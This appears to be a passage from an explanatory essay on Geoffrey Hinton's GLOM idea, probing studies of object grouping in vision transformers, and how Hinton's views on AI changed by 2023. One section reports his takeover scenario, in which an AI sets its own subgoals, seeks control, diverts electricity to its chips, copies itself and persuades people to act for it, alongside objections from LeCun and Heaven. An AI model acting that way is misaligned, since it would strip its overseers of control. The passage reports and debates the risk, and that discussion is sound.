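Modi and Rawat now say they were wrong to assume that the internal layers of a transformer naturally encode part-whole hierarchies. Large pretrained models may still learn some of the grouping without GLOM's structure. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for this grouping in models without changing their weights. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the vectors for two image patches whether the patches came from the same object. Most pairs don't,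 so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | How it was trained | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching altered views of the same photograph | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Naming the main object in a photograph | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching photographs with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Restoring missing regions | 76.3% |

MAE learned by filling gaps, the task Hinton chose for GLOM, and it did worst. That agrees with his remark that this task would not produce islands by itself. DINOv2, which did best, learned by a method related to the crop-matching he had thought unsuitable for recognising objects.

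The models also seem to use this information. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of DINOv2's vectors that the probe relied on, a standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. But the grouping did not build up through the layers as it should in GLOM. In a test picture with several red cars, the middle layers distinguished the cars, while the later layers increasingly treated them as the same thing. GLOM's higher levels are supposed to combine the parts of one car into a whole rather than group cars by type.

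High average accuracy also hides worse performance on distant patches, because two patches from the same object are usually close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) used a similar probe on DINO models. It correctly joined 97.5% of pairs from the smallest objects but only 61.6% from the largest, mainly because the signal faded as patches of the same object got further apart. In GLOM, an island should hold together across the whole of a large face, but these transformers only tend to group nearby patches.

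Singal also paired patches on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with patches on the rest of the object. The probe joined them as often as it joined two patches within the whole. This is correct for the mug as a whole, but it is no evidence of a separate level for the handle. But the probe had learned only to recognise whole objects, so it could have missed a part level even if there was one.

Models have done poorly when tested directly on parts. *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify and outline the visible parts of objects in 1,068 images, which covered 534 kinds of object and 862 kinds of labelled part. LISA-13B, which can answer questions about a picture and mark regions in it, drew outlines that overlapped the correct ones by only 5.9% on average. Further training on images with labelled parts raised this to 33.6%, so much of the failure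 came from a lack of suitable training, which a different architecture would not necessarily fix. An overlap of a third is still poor, though these were fairly small models from before mid-2025.

More capable models have trouble when a part is missing. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed an essential part from the object in each of 118 photographs and asked ten models whether that part was visible. The models correctly said yes for 93% to 98% of the original photographs. For the edited ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly said no only 44.1% of the time, GPT-5.2 57.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the ten, 75.4%. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2. Telling the models that an object detector had failed to find the part improved most of their scores, but none scored above 82.2%.

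Guo and colleagues describe their collection as a small diagnostic test, and newer models may do better. They think the models rely on which parts an object usually has, and so detect engines on an aeroplane that has none. GLOM could make the same mistake. eGLOM repaired its distorted ellipses by relying entirely on the top-down prediction in the last round, and a system that did this with a photograph of an aeroplane might fill in the engines too.

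## What did Hinton think deep learning lacked, and what changed his mind by 2023?

GLOM was one of several things Hinton thought neural networks needed. He described others to Karen Hao in October 2020, a few weeks before he had the idea for GLOM, in an interview published as MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). When Hao asked why he was so sure that deep learning would be enough to replicate all of human intelligence, Hinton said it was "going to be able to do everything", but that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs".

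His example of a breakthrough was the transformer, introduced in 2017, which gave networks much better vectors for the meanings of words. He wanted more ideas like it, particularly about how vectors could carry out reasoning, and much bigger networks. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had 175 billion weights. Hinton called it a thousand times smaller than the brain, though his own figures give a ratio of about 570. GPT-3 could already write plausible text, which suggested that larger networks would do more. He said networks also learned surprisingly well from little data relative to their number of weights, but people did better.

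### The dispute with symbolic AI

Hinton thought neural networks alone could fill these gaps. Supporters of symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field in the 1980s, think intelligence consists of processing symbols such as words. Some critics of deep learning want to combine the two approaches, using neural networks for perception and a symbolic system for higher-level reasoning. In the GLOM paper, Hinton compares this to a car manufacturer who spends fifty years explaining what is wrong with electric motors and then agrees to use them to inject gasoline into the engine.

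Hinton thinks people reason mainly by analogy. He also points out that BERT had been a great success with language, and that an earlier network he helped develop could produce a sentence's parse tree when the task required one. These examples fairly answer the claim that networks can't deal with hierarchies at all, but they don't settle whether vectors are enough for long chains of reasoning, which he had told Hao would need further breakthroughs.

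Hinton told Hao that symbols exist only in the outside world. He believed people who thought the brain uses symbols were making the same mistake as the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who thought that people manipulate mental images as arrays of pixels. Both had taken a familiar way of representing things outside the head and assumed that the brain used it too. Still, he called the symbolic approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try".

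In other interviews from this period, Hinton criticised existing networks and proposed a different kind of network as the remedy. In Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI* (January 2021), he complained that a convolutional network has only one way to represent a square rotated 45 degrees. People can see it as either a tilted square or an upright diamond, and what they know about the shape depends on which they see. He hoped capsules would give networks the frames of reference they lacked.

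By April 2022, in GV's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, he was more concerned with short-term memory. He proposed adding fast weights, connection strengths that change and fade quickly, to the ordinary weights that hold long-term knowledge. For example, "John dislikes Bill because he was rude to Mary" contains a second sentence, "he was rude to Mary". If a network uses the same units to process both, it has to store the main sentence elsewhere temporarily, and fast weights could hold it.

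Hinton had given a talk about this in 1973, but hardware still made it impractical. Chips save time by reusing each weight for many examples, which doesn't work if every example has its own fast weights. He estimated that losing this reuse would make computation about ten times slower. Even so, he didn't think deep learning had "hit any roadblocks", and he noted that it kept improving as it grew.

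Hinton already believed before GPT-4 that deep learning could match human intelligence. By 2023, he had changed his mind about how soon that might happen and about whether the brain was still the better learner.

### What Hinton told Heaven

*Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build* (Heaven, 2023), published on 2 May, describes a conversation at Hinton's house in north London four days before the news broke that he was leaving Google. On 3 May, Heaven interviewed Hinton again, by video link, at *MIT Technology Review*'s EmTech Digital conference. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* is a transcript of that session.

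Hinton was 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google's business. He had no quarrel with the company, and said his praise for it would be more credible once he had left.

GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had made him think that machines would become much smarter than he had expected. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told Heaven. On stage he said he used to think that computer models weren't as good as the brain, and that improving them was a way to learn how the brain works. Now he thought that the models, which learned by backpropagation, probably learned differently from the brain, and that their way might be better.

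Hinton estimated that large language models had at most a trillion connections, a hundredth of the brain's total, but that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. This was one of his reasons for concluding that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's, because it packs more knowledge into each connection. In 2020 he had used nearly the same comparison to show how much networks still had to grow.

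The comparison is rough because a brain also uses its connections for seeing, walking and much else that a count of facts leaves out, and because GPT-4 had learned from far more text than anyone could read. In the interview that Synced published, Hinton himself had said that people have trillions of connections but live for only one or two billion seconds, while networks have fewer connections and much more training. GPT-4's knowledge therefore shows that backpropagation is good at compressing a lot of data into relatively few connections, but not that GPT-4 would learn more than a brain from the same experience.

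Hinton replied that people no longer had a clear advantage in learning new tasks. After its initial training, a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples. That autumn, in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, he said that earlier comparisons had been between an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network. With a trained model, the difference is much smaller. Using a trained model is a fairer test of how quickly each learns something new, but it leaves out how much text the model needed beforehand.

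GPT-4 also seems to have changed what Hinton would accept as evidence of understanding. In 2020 he told Hao that it wasn't clear how much GPT-3 understood. He found it harder to deny that a robot understood if it could open a drawer, take out a block and say what it had done. By 2023 he accepted the answer to a written puzzle as evidence. He told GPT-4 that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow.

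One puzzle is weak evidence about reasoning in general, and Hinton still thought people reasoned better than the models, whose reasoning he put at an IQ of about 80 or 90. He compared chatbots with a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, that can judge positions and suggest moves but can't work through sequences of moves and replies. Such a program would still play quite well. He expected chatbots to gain something like this missing ability to search ahead, which would let them check their beliefs for consistency and make them much smarter.

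Heaven also raised the models' tendency to make things up. Hinton replied that people do this too, since human memory fills gaps with plausible details, and that computers just need more practice at getting the details roughly right. His reply weakens the claim that a model that makes things up can't understand anything, but the made-up details are just as much of a problem for anyone relying on the answers.

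### Copying weights and learning from others

Hinton's other main argument was that digital networks can share what they learn. Identical copies of a network can train on different data and then average the resulting changes to their weights. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. Doing the same for every weight keeps the copies identical and lets each one learn from the other's data. Hinton told Heaven that with 10,000 networks, it is as if "as soon as one person learns something, all of us know it".

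People can't do this because no two brains are exactly alike, so one person's connection strengths would be no use in another's brain. In 2021 Hinton had considered a similar problem within a single brain, which was how GLOM's columns could share their knowledge. He wrote that the weights in a real brain "cannot easily be copied", and proposed distillation as a substitute. He thought it worked quite well, though it was "not as effective as sharing weights".

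The GLOM paper estimates how much this sharing could help. The visual system has about 10¹³ synapses, but people fix their eyes on something only about 10⁹ times in their first ten years. That is 10,000 synapses for every glance, but a cautious statistician would want more examples than synapses. If the system consists of 10,000 columns that teach one another, the networks in each column have only about 10⁹ synapses in total, and the columns together receive about 10¹³ examples. That gives 10,000 examples for each synapse in a column, although many of the examples are very similar.

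Two years later, Hinton made much the same calculation for machines, using the same number. On stage with Heaven, he said that 10,000 copies could see 10,000 times as much data as one. He said a doctor who has seen 100 million patients can likewise notice trends that a doctor who has seen a thousand never could.

In the abstract for a Cambridge lecture on 25 May 2023 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), Hinton contrasted two ways for computers to pass on knowledge. If a computer's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own hardware, it can teach a younger computer only by distillation, in which the younger one learns to mimic its outputs. He called this "a slow and painful process". Digital copies can instead share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. The abstract doesn't mention GLOM, so it is only an inference that his work on its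 columns contributed to his later fears. In 2021 he treated the brain's inability to copy weights as a difficulty for a theory of vision, and did not conclude that machines might outdo people.

Distillation also has advantages that Hinton left out of his 2023 argument. Columns that learn separately make somewhat different predictions, and he expected their average to be much better than any single prediction. Identical copies would all make the same mistake on the same input. Distillation works between networks that receive different kinds of input, such as the sharp centre and the blurred edge of the eye's view.

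### The dangers, and Heaven's doubts

Hinton's main fear was that AI would take control. Machines did not evolve, so they have no built-in drive to eat or reproduce. He told the EmTech audience that things might turn out well if people could give them the right goals, but he expected someone to let them set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a larger goal. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would soon work out that control was useful. For example, he told Heaven, it might divert electricity to its own chips or make more copies of itself.

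A system like this might not need to operate anything directly, because it could persuade people to act for it. Hinton compared people in that position to a two-year-old choosing between peas and cauliflower without realising they can refuse both. He also worried about people misusing AI to win wars and manipulate voters, and named Vladimir Putin and Florida governor Ron DeSantis. He expected large gains in productivity to put people out of work and make the rich richer.

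Hinton had no solution. He said on stage that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies were competing with one another and the United States was competing with China. He hoped governments would cooperate against a threat to all of them, as they had over nuclear weapons.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Heaven that machines would certainly become smarter than people but would not dominate them for that reason. Even among humans, he said, the smartest are not the most dominating. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence brings a wish to rule, but Hinton's argument requires only that machines have a goal that more control would serve. It also assumes that people will give machines goals and considerable freedom in pursuing them. When Heaven was writing, experimental projects such as AutoGPT, which connected chatbots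 to other programs, could only string together simple tasks. Bengio was less dismissive than LeCun and had seen no solid argument that would rule out risks on the scale Hinton described.

Heaven found Hinton's argument sobering and shared his pessimism about whether people can act together against serious threats. But he wanted people to focus on harms such as lost jobs, entrenched inequality, and worsening sexism and racism. He wrote that he still couldn't "make the jump from large language models to robot overlords". He didn't say which step of Hinton's argument fails, and suggested he might just be an optimist.

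### How sudden was the change?

Hinton had been working with much of the argument for years, though he may have reached his conclusion suddenly. In the interview that Synced published, he already called backpropagation "too good an algorithm for the brain". He had tried to develop an alternative that a brain could use more easily, and was very disappointed when it worked no better than a simpler method he had introduced in 2006.

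In April 2022 Hinton told GV that there would be two kinds of computer. "Immortal" ones keep their knowledge separate from their hardware, so the same weights can run on another machine if one breaks. "Mortal" ones would learn to use the peculiarities of their own hardware, and their knowledge would die with them unless it was distilled into newer machines. He drew the same contrast in Cambridge a year later, but in 2022 he was more interested in what mortal computers could do. He imagined a toaster with a two-dollar chip that could hold a conversation about how its owner liked toast.

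Hinton later said on the MIT CBMM panel that he had an "epiphany" that spring while thinking about analog computation and how to save energy. He realised that digital systems, with their identical copies, might be better than brains. For 50 years he had believed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he no longer really believed this. His account fits with what he told Heaven about GPT-4, whose performance gave him evidence that digital systems learned well, while his hardware research suggested a reason.

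GPT-4 was probably not the only model that influenced Hinton. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) reports that he grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), interviewed on the day of the Google announcement, he said he had been unable to sleep for months. If AI was the reason, his anxiety may have begun before GPT-4 came out in March.

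Hinton had worried about some uses of AI before 2023, including autonomous weapons. As for machines taking over, he told the EmTech audience that he "used to think it was way off". In 2022, when GV's interviewers asked what he most hoped to see in AI during his lifetime, he said it had already happened, because people had accepted that his kind of learning worked. He also said he had always believed true AI was about five years away. That is hard to reconcile with "way off", although he was partly joking and true AI would not necessarily take over.

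Even one of Hinton's explanations for his fear reused an idea from the 2022 interview. He told GV then that mildly depressed people judge the chance of a personal disaster about right, while happy people underestimate it, and he used this to explain why he was so critical of his own ideas. In 2023 he gave Heaven a similar account of optimists, pessimists and the mildly depressed, and said he was mildly depressed himself, "which is why I'm scared".

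### Hinton's views in 2025 and 2026

Hinton has continued to warn that AI could take over. In a 2025 CBS News interview, covered in TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*, he said he hadn't expected AI to get this far in only 40 years. He later told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that the money and talent going into the field would probably bring superintelligence even sooner than he had expected. By "maternal instincts", he means building AI that cares about people. A mid-2026 profile, compiled by CEO Interviews from his public appearances, described him as more optimistic about that possibility than a year or two earlier.
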